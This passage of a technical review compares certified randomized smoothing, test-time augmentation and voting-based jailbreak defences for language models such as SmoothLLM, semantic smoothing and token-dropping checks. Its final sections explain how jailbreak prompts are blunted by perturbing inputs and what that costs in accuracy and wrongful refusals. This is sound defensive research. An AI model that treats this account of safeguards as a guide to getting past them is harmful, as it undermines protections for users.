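The earlier one-dimensional example shows the problem. The base model answers A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, A gets 95% of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.85. If the system picks σ = 1.5 for the input 0.5, which is well within that radius, A gets only 47% of the vote there. The vote then returns B, which contradicts the certificate at 0.

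In high dimensions, even tiny differences in σ are a problem. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 13.9, with a standard deviation of only about 0.18 across copies. At σ = 0.26, the typical length is 14.4, about three standard deviations away. The two sets of copies hardly overlap, so the vote at one noise level guarantees little about the vote at the other. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* proves a valid certificate for noise that varies with the input, but σ can change only very slowly from one input to the next. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) later tested that method and found lower clean accuracy than with a fixed σ, for example 59.1% against 63.6% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50.

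### A memory of earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues restore the guarantee by storing every input with its answer and certified region. If a new input falls inside an old region, the system returns the old answer. If the new input lies outside all old regions but its own region overlaps one with a different answer, the system shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap.

The memory makes the certificates consistent, but the answer to an input can depend on earlier inputs. An attacker who submits an altered image first could make the system store a wrong answer for a region, and a clean image that later fell in the same region would get that answer too. The memory also grows with every input. In the experiments, no two regions with different answers overlapped, so the memory never changed an answer.

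The changes in clean accuracy therefore come from the choice of σ. For noise-trained networks, choosing σ per image lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.9% to 77.2% and raised it on ImageNet from 66.6% to 67.8%. Each figure is the best over several training noise levels, so this isn't a comparison at one fixed σ. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet.

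The method is supposed to keep the label that the starting σ gives and enlarge only its radius. But the published algorithm looks up the leading class again at every step, often from a single noisy copy, so the label can change during the search for σ. The search also adds gradient calculations for every image, though most of the computation still goes to classifying the 100,000 noisy copies used for certification.

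### Choosing the second noise from a noisy first look

Lyu and colleagues avoid the need for a memory by choosing the noise only from an image that is already noisy. Their system makes each vote in two steps:

1. It adds noise at level σ₁ to the image. A small network reads the result and produces a mask, which gives each pixel a weight from 0 to 1.
2. It multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise. The more the mask removes, the less noise this step needs.

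The system then combines the two noisy images and classifies the result. An attacker can influence the mask only through the first noisy image, and the noise limits how much any small change can affect it. A theorem from differential privacy, the study of how much an output can reveal about its input, bounds the combined effect of both steps. The whole procedure gets the same guarantee as ordinary smoothing at a level σ that satisfies

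1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²,

where σ₂ is the level for the second step before any reduction. In the experiments, σ₁ and σ₂ were both √2 times σ.

The reduction in noise depends on the kind of attack. Lyu and colleagues limit how far an attacker can change each pixel, and under that limit a masked pixel adds nothing to the total change. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the second step needs only half the noise. Under a limit on Euclidean distance, the attacker could concentrate the entire change in the visible pixels, so masking would not reduce the noise needed.

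| Test | σ | Standard smoothing | Two-step smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 on a large background | 0.50 | 56.6% | 69.8% |
| Open or closed mouth in face photographs | 0.50 | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 43.6% | 44.5% |

The gain is large when most of the picture is irrelevant, as in the second row, where Lyu and colleagues placed each CIFAR-10 picture on a background with nine times its area. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the difference is less than a point. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

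### Deleting more from longer texts

For text, the perturbation can be the random deletion of tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. A long review may still be recognisably negative after losing 90% of its tokens, while a short one may not. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the deletion rate rise with length. For a text of n tokens, the rate in their experiments is

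max(p, 1 − k/n),

where p is the minimum rate and k is the number of tokens that an average-length text keeps at that rate. If the average is 200 tokens and p is 0.8, then k is 40. A text of 400 tokens loses 90% and also keeps about 40. A text of 50 tokens loses 80% and keeps about 10. The minimum is there because a short text would otherwise lose so little that it could get no certificate.

This rate varies with the input too, so the proof for a fixed rate no longer applies. But the variation is easy to bound here, because a certificate for edit distance covers all texts within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original, and r edits can change the length by at most r. Adding one token to the 400-token text raises its deletion rate only from 0.9 to about 0.90025.

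Two similar texts also share many possible copies. If a copy keeps m tokens from their common part, a text of length n with deletion rate ψ produces it with probability ψⁿ⁻ᵐ(1 − ψ)ᵐ for each way of choosing those tokens. The same formula gives the probability for the edited text, so Huang and colleagues can calculate the largest possible change in the vote shares. Since the rate depends only on length, the algorithm checks each combination of edit counts rather than every possible text. It increases r until the leading label might lose.

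On four tasks, including spam detection and sentiment analysis, adapting the rate of deletion or masking to each input gave clean accuracy 0 to 2 percentage points lower than fixed rates did, but raised the average certified radius by more than half. All methods used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it, so the adaptive rate added no model runs.

### A comparison at the same radius

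Hedayatnia and colleagues compare several image methods on CIFAR-10 using the same 110-layer classifier, which removes much of the advantage of a stronger classifier. The table shows their results at a certified radius of 1.0, with the ten-network ensemble of Horváth and colleagues added.

| Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.0 | Networks run per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network | 66.0% | 22.0% | 1 |
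| Ten noise-trained networks | 69.0% | 29.8% | 10 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62.0% | 23.0% | 2 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 72.8% | 42.8% | 2 |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on bad cases | 75.2% | 46.6% | 2 |

With an ordinary classifier, the denoiser gives slightly lower clean accuracy than noise-augmented training. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, which are what it will receive in use, adds almost 11 points. The best results therefore come from combining a denoiser with a form of noise-augmented training. The last three rows require more computation than the number of networks suggests, because the diffusion model is much larger than the classifier.

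The evidence for training on bad cases is weaker. The method's 2.4-point advantage in clean accuracy amounts to 12 images out of 500. On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, clean accuracy was 73% with an unmodified classifier, 76% after ordinary fine-tuning and 79% after fine-tuning on bad cases, but that test had only 100 images. At σ = 1.00, the figures were 59%, 67% and 68%.

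## Averaging over flips, crops and colour changes

Randomized smoothing sacrifices some clean accuracy to obtain a certificate. Test-time augmentation provides no certificate, and people mostly use it to raise clean accuracy, so there is usually little reason to use a set of transformations that lowers it.

According to Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, the method assumes that the average prediction over transformed copies stays close to the prediction on the original. In symbols, E[f(T(x))] ≈ f(x), where T is a random transformation and f returns class probabilities. If the two were exactly equal on every input, averaging over enough copies would leave every answer unchanged. To raise accuracy, the average has to differ from the original prediction, mainly on inputs that the base model gets wrong.

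### What the average has to beat

Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, proves when averaging helps a model that predicts a number, with squared error as the measure. For any set of copies,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the copies − disagreement,

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the copies' predictions and their mean. Disagreement is never negative, so the average does at least as well as the copies do on average. If the errors also have mean zero and are uncorrelated between copies, averaging m copies divides the error by m.

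However, the theorem doesn't establish whether the average beats the prediction on the original image, which is what a user wants to know. Suppose the right answer is 1, and the model predicts 0.9 on the original and 0.5 and 0.1 on two crops. The average is 0.5, and its squared error of 0.25 is better than the copies' average error of 0.36 but much worse than the original's error of 0.01. By the same equation, the average beats the original only when disagreement exceeds the extra error that the transformations cause. Here disagreement is 0.11 and the extra error is 0.35.

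It is also unrealistic to assume uncorrelated errors, because the same model makes every prediction. Kimura expects the correlations to be very high, which makes many transformations redundant. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.99, removing one transformation left the error the same or lower in about 49% of trials.

Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, derive a similar balance for two classes and two views, the original and one altered copy. Let a be the accuracy on the original, b the accuracy on the copy, and d the share of inputs on which the two labels differ. In these terms, their equation becomes

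change in error = (a − b)/2 − d/4.

With a = 80%, b = 78% and d = 10%, error falls by 1.5 points. But the equation counts a split between the two views as only a quarter of an error. If a coin toss settles each split, the last term disappears and error instead rises by 1 point. Two hard votes therefore can't raise accuracy unless the copy is easier to classify than the original. Otherwise, any gain from two views has to come from the model's confidence, which only a soft vote uses.

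Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) report results in *StableTTA* that fit this argument. They made 32 copies of each ImageNet picture and mirrored each with probability one half, so there were only two distinct pictures to vote on. The accuracy of AlexNet (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) stayed at 56.5% with a hard vote and rose to 57.4% with averaged logits.

### Thirty views and 128 views

Shanmugam and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Their standard policy combines 2 flips, 5 crops and 3 scales (the original size and zooms of 4% and 10%) into 30 views of each picture. Their expanded policy produces 128 views from 8 on-off transformations and 12 adjustable ones at 10 strengths each, including changes to colour and contrast.

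The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a plain average and for an average with learned weights.

| Data and network | Plain, 30 views | Learned, 30 views | Plain, 128 views | Learned, 128 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | +1.65 | +1.69 | +0.49 | +1.27 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +1.13 | +0.97 | +0.34 | +0.83 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | +1.31 | +1.05 | +0.66 | +1.39 |
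| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | +2.79 | +3.13 | +1.34 | +1.51 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-18 | +0.43 | +1.24 | +0.27 | +0.58 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.11 | +0.92 |
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | +0.19 | +2.34 | +0.20 | +1.55 |
| Flowers-102, InceptionV3 | +0.79 | +1.88 | +0.03 | +1.85 |

The plain average helped in every case here, though some gains on Flowers-102 are within the variation between runs. Elsewhere, on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, the plain average over 128 views clearly lowered a small network's accuracy, from 74.4% to 73.4%. The gains also hide corruptions, as in the earlier ResNet-18 example.

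Adding more views did not necessarily raise accuracy. The networks had trained with flips and crops, but not with most of the transformations in the expanded policy, and a plain average weights helpful and unhelpful views equally. Using only the prediction from the most confident view was even worse, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 72.0% with 128 views.

Part of InceptionV3's large gain may make up for an unfavourable set-up. Its accuracy before averaging was 69.7%, while Li and colleagues list 77.3% for the same architecture without augmentation.

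Shanmugam and colleagues found that networks gained less from averaging if their answers already stayed the same under the transformations. The gain also shrank with more training data. They enlarged the Flowers-102 training set in steps, and ResNet-50's gain almost vanished once the set had 60–70% more images.

The opposite case is a model that has seen very few examples. Bai and colleagues gave networks one labelled picture for each of five new classes. Their system slightly distorts a picture, adds noise and uses a diffusion model to restore it with the original as a guide. It then averages the network's internal features over the original and the restored variants, giving the original half the weight. Accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 60.0% to 62.9% with one variant and to 64.9% with three. These gains are larger than flips and crops usually bring, but the diffusion model also adds information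 from its own training data.

### Why crops help some pictures and spoil others

A crop or zoom changes which objects fill the picture. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if it shows several objects, and Shanmugam and colleagues found that averaging over crops favours small or off-centre ones. For one picture, the base network correctly predicted the label "palace", but averaging changed the prediction to "dome". The same tendency can correct a mistake when the label names the smaller object, such as the lamp shade on a table lamp or the guacamole on a plate. Some of the predictions that averaging makes wrong therefore describe part of the picture correctly but don't match its label.

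Other mistakes involve classes that look alike. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, so zooming in removes a useful clue. An Egyptian cat is easier to mistake for a tabby in a close view of its fur.

Averaging changed far fewer labels on the flower pictures, which have fewer competing objects. Accuracy rose most for roses, probably because any crop that contains petals shows their texture. It fell most for bougainvilleas, which are distinguished by a small white stamen that a crop can miss.

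Difficulty alone doesn't predict which classes gain from averaging. ResNet-50 was equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies before averaging, but only primulas improved. The primula photographs are more alike in colour, texture and scale, while flips and crops may not cover the ways sword lilies vary. These explanations come from looking at examples, and nobody tested them by changing one feature at a time.

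### Learning how much each view should count

A weighted average can reduce the influence of harmful views. Shanmugam and colleagues calculate the score of class c as

score(c) = Σₘ θₘ,c · aₘ,c,

where aₘ,c is the network's prediction for class c on view m, and θₘ,c is a weight learned from labelled validation images. The base network doesn't change. In a simpler version, each view has one weight for all classes. The method uses held-out images to choose between the two versions.

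Learning separate weights for each class takes a lot of data. With 30 views, ImageNet would need 30,000 weights, learned from only about 25 images per class. The method consistently chose one weight per view on ImageNet and class-specific weights on Flowers-102. With the standard policy, learned weights were much more accurate than the plain average for three of the four networks on Flowers-102. They made little difference on ImageNet, where the plain average was slightly better for two networks.

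On ImageNet, the method learned to leave out the views with a 10% zoom. It kept only 37 of the expanded policy's 128 views for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 20 on Flowers-102. A deployed system can skip the rest, which saves most of the computation.

A transformation's weight is weak evidence of whether it is useful in general. In the 2020 tests, blur consistently got a high weight and changes in contrast got zero. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of 12 transformations, in which blur got zero and an automatic contrast adjustment consistently got a positive weight. A transformation can get zero because it is harmful or because others in the set already provide the same information.

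Kimura gives a formula for the best weights under squared error, but it requires inverting a matrix of the views' errors, which is unstable when the errors are highly correlated. Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes*, instead choose the weights that make the observed labels most probable under a statistical model, which also suppresses unhelpful transformations. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) combines learned weights with the original prediction, and usually limits the weights' influence so that the predicted class stays the same.

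Much of the effect of averaging can also fail to show up in accuracy. The 2025 paper studies conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 99% on ImageNet, averaging with learned weights reduced the average set size from 37.8 labels to 31.2. Averaging corrected the top answer in only 3% of the cases where the set shrank. In many others, it moved the right label up the ranking, for example from 200th place to 100th, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

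### Smaller gains on newer networks

Li and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more recent recipe. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with a soft vote over 32 random versions of each picture.

| Transformation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Flip | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Small crop | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Erasing a patch in a tenth of copies | 80.8% | 81.1% |
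| Rotation, shift, scaling and shear | 77.2% | 80.4% |

Flips and crops changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Stronger geometric changes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points, even though changes such as a slight rotation preserve the correct label.

The same paper proposes a kind of crop that adds almost no computation. A network first turns the picture into a grid of internal features, and its last layers turn that grid into class scores. The system computes the grid once, crops it in two ways, and runs only the last layers on the full grid and both crops. This raised the accuracy of an older ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 77.5%, slightly more than ten ordinary crops did. Among stronger networks, ConvNeXt-Base rose only from 84.1% to 84.2%, and EfficientNet-B4 fell from 83.4% to 83.1%.

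### Medical images where averaging failed

In April 2026, Medeiros found much larger losses. He tested four models on three sets of medical images: tissue samples (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). Each transformed copy could combine flips, crops and rotations of up to 15 degrees with blur and changes in brightness and contrast. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, after averaging the class probabilities over 50 copies.

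| Data | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | −5.3 | −0.6 | −28.6 | −31.6 |
| DermaMNIST | −0.5 | −0.1 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| BloodMNIST | −7.7 | −8.8 | −14.8 | −10.0 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 pairs. Three of the drops were smaller than one percentage point, and the smallest was about two images out of 2,005. The drops were much larger for the convolutional networks on PathMNIST, where ResNet-18 fell from 87.0% to 55.4%.

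Medeiros argues that these losses arise because the transformed images differ systematically from those in training, and the results support him. Random scatter between copies can't explain losses this large, because averaging would remove most of the scatter. Replacing the original with a single transformed copy lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on PathMNIST by up to 43 points, and using more copies recovered only part of the loss. On BloodMNIST, the same network lost 21.1 points with one copy and 9.2 with ten. Majority voting, averaging and confidence-weighted averaging gave similar results, as expected if the network makes the same mistake on most copies of an image.

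The abstract's claim that the damage worsens with more views conflicts with this partial recovery, but it fits a follow-up test that added the original image to the average. ResNet-18 on BloodMNIST lost 2.6 points with the original and one transformed copy, and 7.2 points with the original and ten. Adding copies reduces the original's weight in the average, in this case from one half to one eleventh.

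### Normalisation, training and image size

Batch normalisation may cause part of the problem. It rescales values inside a network using averages and variances recorded during training, and transformed images can shift those statistics. Medeiros re-estimated them from transformed test images and kept the original image's prediction in the average. With ten copies, this reduced ResNet-18's accuracy loss on BloodMNIST from 7.2 points to 1.3, but the same method made accuracy worse on PathMNIST.

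Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, because logistic regression doesn't use it and still lost 7.7 points on blood cells. The kind of transformation also affected accuracy. ResNet-18 scored 95.7% on the original BloodMNIST images. With 25 copies, it scored 90.1% when only brightness, contrast and blur were changed, 88.1% with only geometric changes, and 85.4% with both.

The images were only 28 pixels wide, so a rotation of 15 degrees alters a large share of the pixel values. All the models trained from scratch on unaltered images, while the ImageNet networks that Shanmugam and colleagues tested had trained with flips and crops on much larger pictures. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters. The medical results are good evidence against applying test-time augmentation without testing it first, but they don't show that it would fail on full-size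 scans with a network trained for these transformations.

Kimura recommends training the model with the same transformations used in the average, much as models for smoothing are trained on noisy inputs. When retraining is impossible, learning a weight for each view can partly substitute, because the average can then leave out views that the model handles badly.

### Testing whether a small gain is real

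Most gains from test-time augmentation are only a percentage point or two, which can easily arise by chance on a small test set. Suppose averaging corrects 40 wrong predictions and makes 25 correct ones wrong in a test set of 1,000 images. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

The other 935 images don't favour either method, because both are right or both are wrong on them. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the 65 images where one method is right and the other wrong. If averaging made no real difference, each of these would be as likely to be a correction as a corruption, like 65 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

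(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225/65 ≈ 3.46.

This gives p ≈ 0.06 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and an exact binomial test gives about 0.08. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence for a gain is suggestive but weak. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from −0.1 to +3.1 points.

A test that ignores the pairing would be much less sensitive. If the accuracies of 80.0% and 81.5% came from two separate sets of 1,000 images, p would be about 0.39. The p-value also depends on how many answers change. With 17 corrections and 2 corruptions, accuracy would again rise by 1.5 points, but p would be about 0.0006. The test is only fair if the user chose the transformations and weights on other images, since the best of many policies will often look good by chance.

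The medical study's one gain, 1.6 points for ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST, is a net improvement of about 32 of 2,005 images. By McNemar's test, this is significant at the 0.05 level only if the images that voting corrected and the images it made wrong total no more than about 266. The paper reports only the two accuracies, so the gain could be real or due to chance.

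## Votes that decide whether a prompt is harmful

The labels that a classifier gives to copies of a picture can be counted as votes. But a chatbot writes free text, so ten copies of one question can produce ten differently worded replies that are all correct. Some defences for language models therefore take a vote on a yes-or-no question about each reply, such as whether it is harmful. They are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to make a model produce text it would normally refuse to write.

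### How SmoothLLM chooses a response

The best-known defence of this kind comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, who noticed that many jailbreaks stop working when a few of their characters change. SmoothLLM does the following with every prompt, benign or not:

1. It makes N copies and changes q% of the characters in each.
2. It runs the base model on every copy.
3. A judge, which can be a simple program or another model, marks each response 1 if it is objectionable and 0 if it isn't.
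4. If more than half of the marks are 1, the verdict is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. The system picks a response at random from those whose mark matches the verdict, and returns it.

The base model receives only edited copies of the prompt, not the original. Robey and colleagues tested three kinds of edit. A *swap* replaces characters at scattered positions with random ones from a set of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces. An *insertion* adds random characters at scattered positions. A *patch* replaces one unbroken run of characters.

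If the query is benign and the judge is accurate, every response gets a 0. The vote is unanimous, and SmoothLLM returns one of the N responses at random. Its clean accuracy therefore equals the base model's accuracy on one edited copy, whatever the value of N. If the base model answers 60% of the edited copies correctly, SmoothLLM is right 60% of the time, whether it uses 5 copies or 101. In the earlier two-label example, voting on the answers themselves with 101 copies raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

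### What a few changed characters can destroy

Suppose a user asks, "A train leaves at 14:35 and takes 48 minutes. When does it arrive?" The answer is 15:23. The prompt has 66 characters, so swaps at q = 5% change three of them. Six of the characters are digits, and about 75% of copies keep all six. In the others, "48" might become "4k", which leaves the model to guess the travel time, or "43", which leads to a confident but wrong answer of 15:18.

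A judge that checks for harmful content does not flag 15:18. If the model is right whenever the digits are unchanged, SmoothLLM gives the correct time in about 75% of cases, and using more copies does not raise that rate. At q = 10%, only 55% of copies keep all the digits.

Ordinary prose survives such edits better because it is redundant. A reader can guess that "Frxnce" means France, but can't tell from the sentence about the train that "43" should be "48". Names are also hard to recover, since "Jean" can turn into "Dean". Edits may harm code even more, because a model asked why a function fails may explain an error that the edit introduced.

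Long exact strings are especially vulnerable to swaps. In a prompt of 240 characters, q = 5% changes 12 of them. A 20-character string in the middle, such as a file path, stays intact in about a third of copies when the 12 changes are scattered swaps, and in about 86% when they form a single patch, because most patches fall elsewhere.

### The 2023 results

Robey and colleagues measured how two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, performed on harmless prompts. The table gives accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question. Without the defence, Llama 2 scored 76.7% and Vicuna 77.4%.

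| Model and edit | q | 2 copies | 6 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, swap | 2% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 2, patch | 2% | 66.2% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2, swap | 5% | 55.1% | 59.1% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 2, patch | 5% | 58.0% | 64.4% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| Vicuna, swap | 2% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 70.7% |
| Vicuna, patch | 2% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
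| Vicuna, swap | 5% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Vicuna, patch | 5% | 60.2% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 71.9% |

With patches at q = 5% and 20 copies, accuracy fell to 70.3% for Llama 2 and 71.9% for Vicuna, according to the paper's main text. Swaps at the same setting lowered accuracy about twice as much, by 12.4 and 11.3 points. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, so Llama 2 with two swapped copies, at 55.1%, had lost most of its advantage over guessing.

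The rise from 2 copies to 20 seems to contradict the argument that more copies don't help. Robey and colleagues say more copies give a better estimate of the majority, but a better estimate of whether the responses are harmful doesn't by itself make the chosen response more accurate.

The judge may partly explain the rise in PIQA accuracy. Some of the attack tests used a judge that marks a response 1 unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An ordinary helpful answer gets a 1, so the vote is between answering and refusing. Suppose that 60% of copies get a right answer, 20% a wrong one and 20% a refusal. When answers win the vote, the system discards the refusals, and 75% of the remaining responses are right. But a tie counts as a refusal, and ties are common with few copies, so the overall chance of a right answer is 48% with 2 copies, 68% with 6, 73% with 10 and 75%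 with 20. If the PIQA tests used this judge, some of the rise could come from discarding refusals, which doesn't change the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

On the other two question-answering tests, accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of copies. Robey and colleagues describe the results with and without the defence as close, but these tests had little room to show a loss:

- *OpenBookQA* has science questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Llama 2 scored 33.8% without the defence and Vicuna 33.1%. With 20 copies at q = 5%, the scores were between 23.2% and 25.8%. The drop is under 10 points, but it removed practically all the accuracy above guessing.
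- *ToxiGen* asks whether a statement is toxic, so guessing scores about 50%. The models scored 51.6% and 52.9% without the defence, and between 46.0% and 51.0% with it. A model that is already close to guessing has almost no accuracy to lose.

They also tested instruction following, with requirements such as writing only in lower case. With 10 copies, performance fell roughly linearly as q rose. They call the loss manageable up to q = 5%. A variant that answers the unaltered prompt avoids most of the loss.

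### Larger losses on arithmetic

More recent tests include GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems in which a single changed digit can ruin a question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran SmoothLLM on three newer open models in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*.

| Model | GSM8K without SmoothLLM | GSM8K with SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.6% | 52.7% |
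| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.6% | 56.4% |

The three models kept between 41% and 59% of their original accuracy. The largest model lost 39 points, so greater ability did not help much. Lost digits could explain a drop of this size. In a 240-character problem with seven digits, all seven stay intact in about 70% of copies with swaps at q = 5%, and in 47% at q = 10%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared eleven defences on six open models and found a smaller but still large loss, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 81% to 55% on GSM8K. Different settings could explain why the loss was 26 points here and 51 in the other study, since it depends heavily on q and the kind of edit. Both studies used models well behind the best available in late 2026. A stronger model might guess more damaged words correctly, but it can't recover a number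 that the prompt no longer contains.

SmoothLLM also takes more computation, because the base model writes N full responses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that multi-round methods such as SmoothLLM used the most computation of those they tested. In 2023, processing ten copies took about four seconds per prompt with Vicuna on an A100 graphics processor. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, gives a response time of 825 seconds for SmoothLLM with Qwen3.5-4B. These times come from different models and set-ups, so they don't show that the method has become slower.

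### Rewriting the prompt instead

Copies that keep the meaning of the prompt should lower accuracy on clean inputs by less. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces random character changes with rewrites by the language model itself. The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the prompt as a structured document.

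The base model responds to each rewritten prompt, and GPT-3.5 classifies each response as an answer or a refusal. The system then returns a random response from the majority group. The user still gets a response to one rewritten prompt, but the rewriting should matter less.

The table shows results for Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, in that order. The first test measures the share of instructions followed across 541 prompts. In the second test, GPT-4 compares responses to 200 prompts with those of an older model, and the score is the share of comparisons won.

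| Method | Instructions followed | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.8 / 44.7 / 60.8% | 86.9 / 90.4 / 92.7% |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 18.7 / 14.3 / 38.3% | 58.7 / 67.9 / 77.6% |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 29.2 / 25.8 / 43.3% | 70.1 / 75.2 / 80.2% |
| Spelling correction | 42.9 / 29.7 / 55.5% | 81.9 / 80.1 / 89.2% |
| Paraphrase | 40.7 / 28.2 / 50.4% | 76.0 / 75.9 / 85.9% |
| Summary | 29.1 / 25.7 / 42.5% | 63.1 / 73.7 / 83.4% |
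| Learned choice of rewrite | 44.2 / 31.1 / 58.7% | 84.4 / 81.9 / 90.3% |

Swaps cut instruction following by more than half on two of the three models. Paraphrasing did much better than swaps, but summarising did no better than SmoothLLM's patches. A summary leaves out details, and in this test those details may include some of the instructions.

The last row uses a small network to select among the rewrites for each prompt. It tends to select spelling correction or a change of tense for benign prompts, and summaries or reformatting for jailbreaks. This brought Vicuna and GPT-3.5 within three points of their undefended scores on both tests. The network was trained on 50 other prompts from the instruction test, which probably helped on that test, but it was not trained on the second test.

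Llama 2 still lost 13.6 points on instructions with the learned choice and 15 points with spelling correction alone. The test prompts presumably contain few spelling mistakes, so a careful correction should have changed little. Each model rewrites its own prompts, so Llama 2 may have made more errors while rewriting.

Ji and colleagues also tested a defence in which a second model paraphrases the prompt once, with no vote. It scored 29.8%, 29.2% and 40.7% on instructions. Smoothing with paraphrases scored about ten points higher on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and a point lower on Llama 2. The vote might have helped by discarding refusals, but the two methods also used different models to paraphrase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

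*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a newer method of this type and compares it with SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing. Its tests use the same 541 prompts and still include Llama 2 among the models.

### Dropping words to check the original answer

In a third design, the altered copies decide only whether the user may see the original answer. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, drop random words, or more exactly tokens, in these steps:

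1. The base model answers the original prompt. If the response contains a typical refusal phrase, the system refuses.
2. Otherwise, the system makes 20 copies of the prompt and drops a random 30% of the tokens from each.
3. The base model writes the first 10 tokens of a response to each copy, and the system looks for refusal phrases in them.
4. If more than 20% of the copies get a refusal, the system refuses. Otherwise it returns the original answer.

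Losing 30% of the tokens severely damages a copy of the prompt, but it can't make a returned answer less accurate, because users never see responses to the damaged copies. The check's drawback for benign queries is *wrongful refusal*, which means refusing a harmless prompt. The check also can't undo a wrongful refusal by the base model, because its first step repeats that refusal. SmoothLLM sometimes could, if most of the edited copies get an answer.

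Cao and colleagues tested 150 real search queries. The share that got an answer fell from 99.3% to 98.7% (one query) with Vicuna and from 95.3% to 92.0% (five queries) with Guanaco, another open model. With GPT-3.5 it stayed at 99.3%. These figures count any reply that doesn't look like a refusal as an answer, so they don't measure accuracy.

Some refusals happen because missing words make a prompt unclear. In Cao and colleagues' example, "Do you like apples?" becomes "Do you apples?", and the model replies that it can't answer such an unclear question. The check can mistake this for a safety refusal. Missing words can also make a harmless question look dangerous. If "How do I kill a Python process?" loses its last two words, it becomes "How do I kill a?", which is no longer clearly about a computer program.

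Dropping more tokens or lowering the 20% threshold causes more wrongful refusals. With Vicuna, raising the threshold to 35% removed the loss on benign queries, but the success rate of one type of attack rose from 10.7% to 15.3%.

The check added 12% to 19% to the normal response time, but Cao and colleagues measured this on jailbreak prompts, where the system can stop after enough refusals. A benign query usually needs nearly all the copies. With all 20 copies, the extra time was 42% to 44%, which is probably closer to the delay for ordinary users.

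### How the vote creates or removes refusals

Refusals on a few copies can have very different effects in these systems. The table gives the calculated chance that a benign query ends in a refusal if the base model would answer the original prompt and refuses each altered copy independently with the probability in the first column. Both SmoothLLM columns use 10 copies.

| Chance of refusal per copy | SmoothLLM, judge looks for harmful content | SmoothLLM, judge looks for refusals | Word dropping, 20 copies |
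|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 37% |
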